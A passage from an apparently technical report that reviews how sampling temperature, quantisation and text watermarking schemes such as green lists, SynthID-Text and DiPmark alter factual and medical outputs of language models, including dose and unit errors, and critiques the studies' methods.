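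One bit is low compared with 17 but far more than "mg" provides. A token has one bit of empirical entropy only if the model gave it a probability of at most one half. After "7.5", both draws would be "mg" 98% of the time, and half of the remaining pairs would have matching secret bits, so the software could encode something only about 1% of the time. The theorem shows that a text can carry a robust watermark if enough of its other tokens are moderately uncertain, but it doesn't provide a way to mark the near-certain ones.

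### What this means for short factual texts

A 200-token discharge letter might have 40 open positions, each with four equally likely options, and 160 near-certain positions, such as "mg". With a green list at δ = 2, marking only the open positions gives an average z-score of 1.8 over the whole letter. Marking all 200 positions raises the average to 2.1, which is still below the threshold for 1% false alarms, and adds about two wrong tokens.

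If the detector could also ignore the 160 near-certain positions, the average z-score would be 3.9, because those positions add random variation but hardly any signal. For this reason, SWEET skips low-entropy tokens both when adding the watermark and when checking for it.

Skipping them helps only if enough open positions remain. At δ = 2, reaching an average z-score of 4 takes about 42 positions with four equally likely options, and reaching 2.33 takes about 15. The methotrexate instruction has eighteen tokens, and perhaps four of them are open. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, so more capable models may leave even fewer positions open.

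A provider could try to compensate with a stronger bias. Raising δ from 2 to 5 increases the share of green tokens at the open positions from 81% to 93%. If the watermark also covers near-certain positions, the same change raises the chance of writing "mcg" from 2.3% to 15.5%.

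## Experiments on temperature and truncation

In experiments on mathematics, raising the temperature did far more damage at positions where the model was nearly certain than elsewhere. Studies of medical tasks usually apply one temperature to the whole text, and most find that changing it has little effect on average scores. These results are compatible, because a wrong dose would barely change the average.

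### Separate temperatures for predictable and uncertain positions

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 using two temperatures, one for positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution was above 0.672 and one for the rest. About four-fifths of positions fall in the second, more predictable group. The researchers varied one temperature at a time and kept the other at 1.

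Raising the temperature at predictable positions lowered scores and could turn the output into nonsense. Raising it at uncertain positions gave much better results, and moderate increases there improved on a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature hurt most at the uncertain positions, where finding a good approach requires some variety.

The number of predictable positions helps to explain this. *ReSET* puts the average answer of DeepSeek's R1 model to an AIME problem at about 12,000 tokens, of which about 9,600 would be predictable. If a single alternative token had a probability of 0.01% at each predictable position, sampling would pick an alternative about once per answer at a temperature of 1 but about 21 times at 1.5, and one wrong digit can spoil a solution.

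The two curves are also hard to compare because a change at predictable positions affects four times as many tokens as one at uncertain positions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one predictable token matters more than one uncertain token. The noise experiment in *ReQAT* is better evidence for that claim, because it disturbed equal shares of both kinds of token and found much greater damage at low-entropy positions.

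### Slips in four-bit models

Storing a model's numbers in four bits each gives wrong tokens more probability at predictable positions but rarely changes which token is most likely. Lowering the temperature at those positions should therefore offset some of this effect. Lee and colleagues tested this in *ReSET* on five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 120 AIME problems and eight runs per problem.

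| Setting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 65.1% |
| Four-bit, ordinary settings | 59.9% |
| Four-bit, other top-p values | 59.2 to 60.3% |
| Four-bit, with min-p added | 58.2 to 59.4% |
| Four-bit, two temperatures with a fixed entropy threshold | 60.9% |
| Four-bit, ReSET | 62.5% |

ReSET, which adjusts the threshold to the uncertainty of the current reasoning step, recovered half the lost accuracy. Its gains were smaller on science questions (1.3 percentage points) and programming (1.0).

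But ReSET also raises the temperature at uncertain positions from 0.6 to 1.0, and much of the gain seems to come from that change. With a temperature of 0.1 at predictable positions and 0.6 elsewhere, the five models averaged 59.7%, no better than with ordinary settings. Raising the temperature at uncertain positions to 1.0 brought the average to 61.6%, and choosing the temperature at predictable positions separately for each model brought it to 62.5%. However, Lee and colleagues report gains in one 7-billion-parameter model from lowering the temperature only at predictable positions, so the evidence on that step is mixed.

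The ordinary settings, a temperature of 0.6 followed by top-p at 0.95, may have left few errors for an intervention to fix. Under these settings, a word that is the only alternative to the most likely one can be sampled only if its original probability is above about 15%. "Mcg" at 1% would therefore already be impossible, and an alternative such as "four" in place of "three" must have had substantial probability to be sampled. Switching top-p off gave 60.2%, which suggests that rare draws from the tail do little harm at this temperature.

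In *ReQAT*, Lee and colleagues tested whether such slips do more damage than changes in the model's most probable token. They ran a full-precision and a four-bit copy of a 14-billion-parameter model side by side. At each step, the entropy determined which copy generated the next token. The table gives the results for one geometry problem.

| Copy choosing predictable tokens | Copy choosing uncertain tokens | Correct answers in eight runs |
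|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Full precision | 6 |
| Full precision | Four-bit | 4 |
| Four-bit | Full precision | 1 |
| Four-bit | Four-bit | 3 |

Results were worse when the four-bit copy chose the predictable tokens than when it chose the uncertain ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that errors at the predictable positions cause most of the four-bit losses. However, running two models at once is slow, and they tried it on only a few problems. With only eight runs, chance also has a large effect on the results. The last two rows show this, since the four-bit model did better alone than with help at the uncertain positions.

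Results with greedy decoding suggest that random slips, in which sampling picks a word other than the model's top choice, explain only part of the loss from four-bit storage. Greedy decoding always picks the top choice, so it would remove the whole loss if slips were the only cause. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for one to five passes over the data, four-bit storage lowered the score by an average of 14.2 percentage points with sampling and 10.7 with greedy decoding. Three-quarters of the loss therefore remained, and it must have come from changes in the model's top choice. The comparison is imperfect because greedy decoding also hurt the full-precision model, which scored 51% with sampling and 44% with greedy decoding after three passes. Even so, a lower temperature could probably have recovered only part of what the four-bit model lost.

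ReQAT retrains the four-bit model repeatedly on the same worked solutions and rewards confidence at predictable positions. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.1% to 65.6%, about the same as a full-precision model with similar training (65.5%). The reward for confidence contributed little to this gain, since the best score without it was 65.9%. In the Llama model, however, the reward raised accuracy from 40.3% to 41.9%.

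### Locks and forks in computer code

Programs also need precision at locks, where one token is right, and variety at forks, where several could work. Suppose a program depends on one fork, where the approach that works has a probability of 30% and one that fails has 70%. The fork is followed by 100 locks, each with a single wrong token that has a probability of 0.1%.

| Temperature | Right approach at the fork | No error at any lock | Working program |
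|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 99% | 23% |
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 37% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 4% | 2% |

The best single temperature is about 1. Using separate temperatures, 2 at the fork and 0.5 at the locks, would produce a working program 40% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested how much a single temperature could achieve. They gave Qwen3-30B-Instruct recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and tried many temperatures. The share solved on the first attempt ranged only from 41.3% to 43.5%. They then had the model write one solution to each of about 10,000 other problems and trained it on these solutions without checking whether they were correct. The share solved rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points.

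The model did not need correct solutions to learn from. In one test, the researchers generated the training text at temperature 2 with no truncation, and about 62% of the samples contained no usable code. Training on this text still raised the score to 48.1%. This fits their explanation that the training reshapes the model's probabilities, making unlikely words even less likely at locks while keeping several options open at forks.

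The evidence is stronger for the half of that explanation about forks. After training, truncation left more tokens as the temperature rose, and the chance of solving a problem in five attempts increased from 53.5% to 71.6%. Such a large gain from extra attempts suggests that the outputs varied more in useful ways.

The main evidence about locks comes from a simulation with locks built into it and from measurements that pool all tokens in real programs. The pooled measurements show less probability in the tail after training, but not where the decrease occurred. In the original model, truncation already left close to one candidate per position, even at higher temperatures. If truncation had removed the distractors, the model can't have sampled them often. This would also be a simpler explanation for the flat results of the temperature test, because temperature has no effect when only one candidate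 is left.

### Eleven decoding methods on medical text

Presacan, Nik and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation*, compared 11 ways of choosing tokens on translation, summarising research articles, answering questions, dialogue and captioning medical images, with 100 examples of each task. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. Five methods were deterministic, including greedy decoding and beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. The other six, including top-k, top-p and min-p, used random sampling.

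Deterministic methods had a small but statistically significant advantage, with a median difference in ROUGE of 0.0029 across 18 pairings of task and model (p = 0.0003). Beam search ranked best overall, and top-p, top-k and a related truncation method, eta sampling, ranked worst. Min-p had the best average rank for summaries.

A difference of 0.0029 is slightly less than the effect of changing one word in a 300-word summary. One wrong dose or one harmless synonym in every summary could produce a difference of this size. Presacan and colleagues mention unsafe dosage advice as a possible result of a poor decoding method, but their scores can't show how often such advice occurred.

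Some differences were larger than the median. When the medical model MedAlpaca answered questions taken from student flashcards, ROUGE was 0.42 with beam search, 0.38 with greedy decoding and 0.30 with eta sampling. Across all tasks, medical models were more sensitive to the decoding method than general ones. The researchers tried several parameter values for each method and kept the best, so badly chosen settings could do more harm than these results suggest.

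### Clinical accuracy at different temperatures

Tests with a fixed set of answers show even less effect. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 clinical cases from a medical manual. The models chose from a list of answers at each stage from diagnosis to treatment. Accuracy at temperature zero did not differ significantly from accuracy at each model's default temperature. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Chai and Zomorrodi also note that a multiple-choice test can't reveal errors in free text.

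Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 medical questions. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 had little effect on the models' accuracy ranking. The ranking could stay the same even if every model got worse, so this result doesn't show that accuracy was unchanged. One model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, did become less accurate.

Some tasks that require more than choosing an option show a clearer decline. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* had models map items of patient data to a standard format, with ten runs at each temperature. GPT-4o mapped 76.5%, 73.2% and 76.8% of items correctly at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, with no trend. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 56.3% and then 54.3%, and its results varied more between runs at the highest temperature. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare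 LLMs* (2026) compared 84 combinations of model, test and knowledge source. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 lowered the score in 52 combinations and raised it in 23, but the median change was only −0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each setting had a single run.

A temperature of zero isn't always best. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. In 40% of them, overall accuracy was highest at a temperature above zero. Some of these results may be due to chance, since small random differences can decide which of four similar scores is highest. But the study also found that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for most models. This could happen when a model's most probable answer is false.

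### How an average can hide changed answers

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and assigns the higher probability to the right answer in 70% of them. Greedy decoding is then 70% accurate. If sampling picks the less likely answer 10% of the time, some right answers become wrong and some wrong answers become right, so accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. Accuracy falls by only four percentage points, although one answer in ten has changed.

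*From Mutation to Medication* (2026) found this pattern in judgements about whether a tumour's mutations make it resistant to a drug. Four models each judged 730 cases three times at a temperature of 1. The overall share of cases that each model judged resistant varied by at most 4.8 percentage points between runs. Yet all three runs agreed on only 75.6% to 88.8% of cases, depending on the model. If every case were equally unstable, a patient given a single verdict would have a 4% to 9% chance of getting the one the model reaches less often.

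Temperature also changed individual answers in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), where a model judged whether a drug had caused a patient's reaction. Temperature had no systematic effect on any of four measures, because the best setting differed from case to case. Choosing the temperature separately for each case, to bring the model's reasoning closer to an expert's, improved performance by 27 percentage points.

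A score can also stay flat because the final task doesn't depend on every fact in the text. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B described molecules for use in drug discovery. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the descriptions became less factually consistent, but the accuracy of predictions made with their help varied by less than 3%. Dosing instructions don't have this tolerance for errors, because patients act on them directly.

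None of these medical studies reports wrong doses, wrong units or missing negations separately for each temperature. *LEMMA* (2025) sorts errors by type, but in mathematics. It found that nonsensical errors were generally absent under greedy decoding and became more common as the temperature rose. Misread questions, wrong formulas and miscalculations were common even under greedy decoding. This fits how temperature works, since raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable, but no setting changes which token is most probable, even when that token is wrong.

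A study of dosing errors would also need far more text than most of these studies used. If 1% of doses are wrong at one temperature and 2% at another, a test of 100 doses at each would find about one error at the first and two at the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study would need about 2,300 doses at each temperature.

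### Different outputs at temperature zero

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it can't use a temperature of exactly zero. Software instead switches to greedy decoding, which vLLM does for any temperature below 0.00001. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that several providers don't guarantee this.

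One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. A machine that kept only four digits would calculate 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 1,000 if it worked from left to right, because it would round away each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1,001. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions behind each logit, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

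The differences are tiny, so they change the greedy choice only where the top two tokens are almost tied. They wouldn't make a model write "mcg" when "mg" leads by 4.6, but they could switch "Take" to "Start" at the beginning of an instruction. If "daily" is the most likely schedule after one and "weekly" after the other, that switch could change the dosing schedule.

The eating disorder study gives a rough idea of how stable diagnoses are at temperatures near zero. It gave 192 case descriptions to eight model configurations at temperatures of 0 and 0.1, and the two diagnoses matched in 97.5% of the 1,536 pairs. The two settings are almost the same, since a token with an original probability of 60% and only one alternative is chosen 98% of the time at 0.1. For the about 38 pairs that differed, the comparison can't separate the effect of rounding from that of the small amount of randomness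 left at 0.1.

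## Experiments on watermarks in medical and fact-based text

Strong watermarks make small open models get facts wrong, even when the right fact is in the prompt. A green-list watermark strong enough for 90% detection lowered the factual accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 12.9 percentage points. The evidence against distribution-preserving watermarks is weaker, partly because researchers sometimes strengthened them until they no longer preserved the distribution.

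### Facts stated in the prompt

Ye and colleagues also used their questions about Wikipedia paragraphs to compare answers written with and without a watermark. They ran 1,000 pairs for each setting, split equally among questions about numbers, dates, identifiers and descriptions. They checked most answers with matching rules that accepted harmless variations, such as a different date format. Answers that left out a required fact also counted as wrong.

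A watermark can correct answers as well as spoil them, so the main measure is net loss, which is the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. To compare schemes fairly, the researchers adjusted the strength of each until a detector recognised the same share of texts at a 1% false alarm rate. The table gives the net loss for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

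| Watermark | 50% detection | 90% detection | 98% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Results for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B were within two points of these. SWEET did worse than the plain green list, even though it doesn't watermark low-entropy tokens. Many factual tokens have too much entropy to be exempt, and because SWEET marks fewer tokens, it probably needs a stronger bias on each to reach the same detection rate.

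The green-list watermark affected numbers and dates most. In one example, the correct answer gave a fasting glucose range of 145–162 mg/dL and a night-time low of 78, but the watermarked answer gave 145–160 and "around 73". A reader without the source would have no reason to doubt the altered figures. Under the SynthID-style watermark, a model changed the court case "Doe v. Smith" to "Doe v. Smithson", and the wrong answer had a lower perplexity than the right one. Errors of this kind occurred in 1.7% of cases.

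Some errors were easier to notice. Another watermarked answer about glucose contained "glucrose" and "milligrm/dltrange", which would warn most readers that something had gone wrong. The unwatermarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 69%. With the green list at 90% detection, perplexity was 12.98, or a typical probability of 8%. The low perplexity without a watermark may explain why the bias had to be so strong, since predictable answers have few tokens that a watermark can easily change.

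All answers used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which may have made the facts easier to displace. If the software applied the penalty to words in the prompt, as vLLM does, it would have discouraged the model from copying the numbers it needed. For the copied dose of 7.5 mg discussed earlier, the penalty would raise the chance of writing "10" from 1% to about 6%, even without a watermark. The unwatermarked answers had the same penalty, so it can't explain the loss by itself, but it could have left the right number with a smaller lead for the watermark to overcome.

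### Direct errors and prefix drift

Ye and colleagues divide a watermark's effect on a token's score into two parts:

change in score = direct perturbation + prefix drift

The direct perturbation is the watermark's effect on the current token, while the drift comes from the watermark's earlier changes to the text.

In the example of a meeting on May 12, suppose that "12" leads "21" by 3 in the logits without a watermark. If the watermark has already made the model write "session" instead of "meeting", the lead might shrink to 1.5. If "21" is then green and "12" red, a bias of 2 puts "21" ahead by 0.5. Neither effect alone would have reversed the order.

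To look for drift, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much information a model takes from each earlier token. They added up the weights on the source tokens that stated the relevant fact. They also switched the watermark off whenever the next token was factual, so any change had to come from the earlier text. As they strengthened the watermark, this total fell under all six schemes.

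The effect also built up over an answer. The researchers asked three questions about the same paragraph and moved one of them from first to second to third. The later the watermarked model answered that question, the less attention it paid to the relevant fact. The question's position made much less difference without a watermark.

To estimate the size of each part, they stopped the watermark from acting on factual tokens and readjusted its strength to restore the detection rate. Under the green list at 90% detection, the loss fell from 12.9 points to 2.4, which suggests that direct perturbation causes about four-fifths of it. At 98% detection, 8.7 of the 22.3 points remained. The remaining loss grew with the length of the answer and made up more than half of the total after about 70 tokens. A dose at the end of a long letter could therefore be wrong even if the watermark never acts on the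 tokens that state it.

However, drift may not explain all of the remaining loss. The published formula removes the bias only from tokens that appear in the source's facts, so a wrong number that isn't in the source could still be green and get a boost.

Raising the attention weights on the relevant facts reduced the loss further, from 2.4 points to 0.9. This is better evidence than the attention measurements alone because it shows the effect of changing attention. But the higher weights might also improve unwatermarked answers, and Ye and colleagues don't report that comparison.

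Rieff and colleagues tested how a watermark acts when a model commits to an interpretation. They wrote the first sentence of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer and applied the watermark to the rest. For a question about a boy with a kidney disease caused by a streptococcal infection, the first sentence described features of a different kidney disease. Without a watermark, this misleading opening lowered accuracy only from 64.0% to 60.7%, because the model usually went back to the patient's history. With the watermark, accuracy after the same opening was 43.5%.

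A helpful opening to another question raised accuracy from 35.3% to 53.3%, and a green list with a δ of 3 reduced it to 38.0%. Each result comes from 200 trials with varying keys, so one unlucky key can't explain it. But Rieff and colleagues chose only three questions, and they don't report how the watermark affected them without the added opening. The experiment therefore shows that a watermark can lower accuracy after a given opening, but not that the opening made the model more vulnerable to the watermark.

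### Right answers with wrong explanations

A doctor who consults a model will usually read its explanation as well as its conclusion. Most medical benchmarks score only the conclusion, so Rieff and colleagues examined both. They tested five watermarks on 11 language models, which answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, and seven vision-language models, which answered 2,000 questions about medical images. Each model had to explain its reasoning before choosing an option.

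For most combinations of model and watermark, accuracy stayed within the margin of error of the unwatermarked result. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to assess the explanations; it wasn't told whether each one was watermarked or which option was correct. It flagged invented terms, misused terms, misspellings, contradictions and several other faults. The table gives the results for Microsoft's Phi-4, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters. The PPL scheme picks tokens by secret scores while limiting how improbable the text becomes.

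| Watermark on Phi-4 | Accuracy | Right option, flawed explanation | Invented terms per 100 answers | Misspellings per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 11.4% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DiPmark | 80.5% | 15.0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max, strengthened | 78.9% | 17.9% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Green list | 80.7% | 20.9% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| PPL | 72.8% | 21.0% | 4.1 | 69.7 |
| SynthID-Text, distortionary | 78.2% | 26.3% | 6.9 | 10.7 |

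The green-list watermark lowered accuracy by less than one point but nearly doubled the share of answers with the right option and a flawed explanation. The SynthID-Text setting more than doubled that share.

The SynthID-Text experiment used tournaments with five candidates per match instead of the usual two. If "mcg" starts with a probability of 1%, five candidates over the 30 rounds used here raise its average probability to about 8%. With two candidates, the average would stay at 1%. The 26.3% figure therefore comes from a deliberately strengthened version of SynthID-Text.

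Some errors were easy to spot, such as "plutonium channels" for potassium channels, or "Pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole, which a pharmacist would probably work out. Errors made entirely of real words are harder to catch. One explanation preferred beta-blockers to calcium channel blockers for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. Rieff and colleagues classed this as a reversal, since beta-blockers can narrow the airways. Another explanation used "duration" in place of "frequency", so it said that benzodiazepines make a channel in nerve cells stay open longer, as barbiturates do, when these sedatives actually make it open more often.

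Misread clues are the category closest to this report's critical tokens. In a misread clue, an explanation uses a detail from the question but gets its number, unit, side of the body or timing wrong. For Lingshu-7B, a medical vision-language model, the share of answers with a misread clue rose from 7.6% without a watermark to 18.6% with the green list, but did not change with DiPmark. However, Lingshu-7B is weak on this test, choosing the right option 24% of the time when guessing would give 20%.

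A physician annotated 500 single answers and 150 pairs without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. The physician agreed well with Gemini on invented terms (kappa 0.75) and contradictory diagnoses (0.67), but only moderately on misapplied terms (0.42) and misread clues (0.44). Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with Gemini about as well as the physician did on invented and misapplied terms. The evidence that watermarks cause invented terms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause misread clues.

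### Differences between schemes and models

The watermarks tended to cause different kinds of error. PPL mostly produced misspellings, while the green list and the strengthened SynthID-Text produced more invented and misapplied terms. DiPmark did the least damage, but the comparison favours it because a weaker watermark should do less harm. Rieff and colleagues aimed for 99% detection with every scheme, but DiPmark reached only 60% on Phi-4's answers in the one setting they tested.

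Harm also grew differently under the two watermarks as detection improved. The researchers measured how often Phi-4's correct answers contained confident errors, meaning fluent reasoning from a false premise. The rate was about 12% without a watermark. With the green list, it rose steadily from 14.2% at a very weak setting to 21.6% at nearly full detection. With SynthID-Text, most of the increase came as detection rose from 84% to 99%. The rate stayed near 13.7% with two candidates per match (48% of answers detected) and three (84%), then rose to 19.1% with four (97%) and 25.0% with five (99%).

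SynthID-Text also affected models from the same family very differently. With four candidates per match, it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 72.8% to 48.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B only from 91.0% to 89.6%. The larger model's answers were also harder to watermark: detection was 79%, compared with 100% for the smaller model. With six candidates, detection for the larger model rose to 93%, and its accuracy was still 90.3%.

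Size alone doesn't explain this resistance. With six candidates, two medical models of the same size lost much more accuracy: UltraMedical-70B fell from 86.6% to 63.1% and OpenBioLLM-70B from 73.8% to 59.2%. Among the vision-language models, the general-purpose Gemma 4 31B was also more resistant than the medical Lingshu-32B. Medical training evidently doesn't protect a model and may make it more fragile, but with so few models, the cause could be some other difference in how their developers trained them.

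Vision-language models can also misreport what an image contains. With the green list, Lingshu-7B made an average of 1.14 claims per question that contradicted the image, up from 0.77. The larger general-purpose models showed no significant change.

A watermark can disturb more text when a model reasons at length before answering. When the green list covered the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, a δ of 5 made the output of four such models 36% to 69% longer. One model kept rechecking whether a patient's calcium was normal after it had reached a conclusion. The accuracy of Qwen3.5 27B fell from 94.6% to 77.1% at this setting, but only to 94.0% at a δ of 3. Watermarking only the final answer avoided most of this damage.

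The paper gives conflicting figures for Llama 3.1 8B under SynthID-Text at full detection. The model's accuracy fell by 24.4 points in the accuracy tests but by only 2.0 points in the audit of explanations. The audit may have used a weaker setting or different questions, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. This matters because the audit found little additional harm in this model, which would be surprising if accuracy had fallen by 24.4 points.

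### The dispute over an earlier medical study

Hastuti and colleagues had already tested watermarks on three medical models, Meditron-7B, BioMistral-7B and MedLlama-3-8B. The models continued medical passages, answered patients' questions and shortened long questions. The watermarks were a green list, SWEET, DiPmark and EXP-edit, which is a variant of Gumbel-max that tolerates edits to the text.

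GPT-4o rated each answer for coherence, relevance (completeness for summaries) and factual accuracy. The researchers combined the ratings into a factuality-weighted score:

0.4 × (relevance + factual accuracy) + 0.2 × coherence

The scores for Meditron-7B ranged from 0.369 for EXP-edit, on both passages and questions, to 0.556 for SWEET on passages. These scores rank the watermarks but don't show how much each one lowered quality, because the comparison has no score for unwatermarked text. In the separate ratings, which do measure the loss, watermarks lowered relevance by 12.4%, coherence by 11.6% and factual accuracy by 11.1% on average. Hastuti and colleagues conclude that factuality often suffers more than coherence, but this depends on counting relevance as part of factuality, because factual accuracy alone fell the least of the three.

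Six people, including two medical practitioners, rated a sample of the answers written with the green list. Their combined scores correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.84), but the correlation for factual accuracy alone was weaker (0.61).

The researchers also counted hallucinated disease terms. Compared with unwatermarked text, the rate rose by 3.2 points with SWEET, 3.1 with the green list, 1.8 with EXP-edit and 0.6 with DiPmark. Software extracted terms that were missing from a human-written reference text, and a term counted as hallucinated if its meaning was too far from the reference. The rate therefore reflects changes of subject as much as errors. In one example, a passage about the decongestant pseudoephedrine went on to mention amphetamine, which counted as a hallucination whether or not the statement about it was true. The software also wrongly extracted "®" and "ings" as medical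 terms.

The results were different for AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. For Meditron's answers to patients' questions, the score rose slightly with the green-list watermark, from 0.264 to 0.273, and fell with the other three.

Rieff and colleagues call the study's findings unreliable because of three flaws. One is that it used instruction-tuned models without a chat template, the markers that tell such a model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. This objection seems partly right. Hastuti and colleagues gave the models only the questions, and a model may continue the text instead of answering. But their main model, Meditron-7B, was further trained on medical text rather than trained to follow instructions, so it would not normally need a chat template. The objection is stronger for the other two models.

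Rieff and colleagues also object that the study stopped generation after 25 tokens, too few to detect a watermark reliably. But the published paper describes passages and answers of about 200 tokens and summaries of under 100, and a sample answer in its questionnaire is well over 100 words long. The high detection rates on Meditron's answers, 99.5% for the green list and 97.5% for DiPmark, would also be hard to achieve with 25 tokens. The 25-token figure may come from the study's code, but Rieff and colleagues give no source for it.

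The last objection, that the study had no paired unwatermarked baseline for measuring hallucinations, is only partly right. Hastuti and colleagues generated unwatermarked text, and GPT-4o compared it with the watermarked version for each prompt. But for hallucinated terms they report only an increase of 0.6 points, which can't be interpreted without the original rate and the number of texts that improved or got worse.

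The study's hallucination rates are weak evidence, but the 25-token limit is not a reason to dismiss the study. Ye and colleagues credit it with showing that watermarking medical text can change a dosage, a date or a legal citation, but its hallucination count covered only disease terms, so it provides little evidence about doses or dates.

### Should a distribution-preserving watermark reduce accuracy?

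Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time. If a watermark leaves the distribution of whole replies unchanged when averaged over keys, the watermarked model must also be right 95% of the time on average, though it will do worse with some keys and better with others. The losses of 2.7 points for the SynthID-style watermark and 3.7 for Gumbel-max therefore need an explanation.

The most likely explanation is that the tested versions did not preserve the distribution. Ye and colleagues adjusted the strength of every watermark to reach 50%, 90% and 98% detection, but don't specify how they did so for Gumbel-max, which has no strength setting in its standard form. Rieff and colleagues used standard distribution-preserving settings on the same Llama model, with answers that were typically a few hundred words long. They detected 84% of the answers watermarked with DiPmark, 86%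 with SynthID-Text and 91% with Gumbel-max. Ye and colleagues report 98% detection for all three on answers of at most 300 tokens, which suggests stronger settings. The texts and detectors differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Repeated contexts within an answer could also cause a loss, unless the software skipped them. The fixed key is a less convincing explanation because the watermark's preferences also depend on the preceding words, so chance gains and losses should largely cancel out across 1,000 different questions.

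Ye and colleagues don't report a second unwatermarked answer to each question, which would have been a useful control because two ordinary samples from the same model also differ. If the model had a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, 4.75% of pairs would go from right to wrong by chance, and another 4.75% from wrong to right. Using the same random seed for both answers doesn't prevent these chance changes, because the texts can diverge after the first changed word.

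The net loss largely corrects for this randomness, since random changes in the two directions should cancel out. In a further test in the paper, with another distribution-preserving method called Unbiased Watermark, 7.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.6 points. About half of the apparent new errors could therefore be ordinary variation. The correction would fail if the researchers had selected questions that the unwatermarked run answered correctly, since those answers could only get worse. Some answers went from wrong to right, however, so the researchers didn't apply such a filter strictly.

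Some of the published figures understate the uncertainty. For Unbiased Watermark, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 3.9 points, but with 1,000 pairs and these numbers of changes, the usual formula gives 1.6 to 5.6. The net loss is still unlikely to be zero. However, the smallest losses in the first table could easily be chance. For example, the 0.5-point loss for the SynthID-style watermark at 50% detection amounts to five answers in 1,000.

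Rieff and colleagues' results at standard settings are closer to what the theory predicts. Across six language models, accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points with SynthID-Text, using two candidates per match, and fell by 0.2 with Gumbel-max. It fell by 1.3 with DiPmark, mainly because Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.6 points. That model also did worse with the other two watermarks, so its single unwatermarked run may have been unusually good.

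With DiPmark, the share of Phi-4's answers that chose the right option but gave a flawed explanation rose by 3.6 percentage points. Rieff and colleagues found this increase statistically significant, but they made several hundred comparisons with a significance threshold of 1%, so a few should pass it by chance.

The lack of a control matters more for another finding. In up to about 40% of the pairs where both answers chose the right option, the two explanations made incompatible claims about the diagnosis. The rate, averaged over the five watermarks, was highest for MedGemma-4B, which chose the right option only 24% of the time, so many of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Its rate was 35% under DiPmark and 32% to 38% under the others. Two unwatermarked answers from a model this weak might disagree almost as often.

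In a small panel, Rieff and colleagues collected 50 unwatermarked answers per model to each of five image questions. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, based on a clinician's ratings, Lingshu-7B scored about 0.27 without a watermark and 0.5 to 0.8 under the strongest watermarks. Gemma 4 31B scored about 0.12 without a watermark and stayed near that level except under PPL. Each watermarked score rests on only five answers, so changing one rating from acceptable to unacceptable would raise it by 0.2. Still, the large increase for Lingshu-7B at several settings is hard to attribute to ordinary variation.

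### From small open models to commercial ones

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that all its Claude models would soon watermark their output to comply with an EU regulation. According to Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), a critical blog post, the text watermark will be a pattern in word choice. Ye and colleagues tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Rieff and colleagues tested open models with at most 70 billion. Neither study directly shows how such a watermark affects a current commercial model.

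A more capable model should usually give the right dose or unit a larger lead over the alternatives, which makes it harder for a watermark to displace. Llama 3.1 70B's stable accuracy and Gemma 4 31B's mostly unchanged performance fit this expectation.

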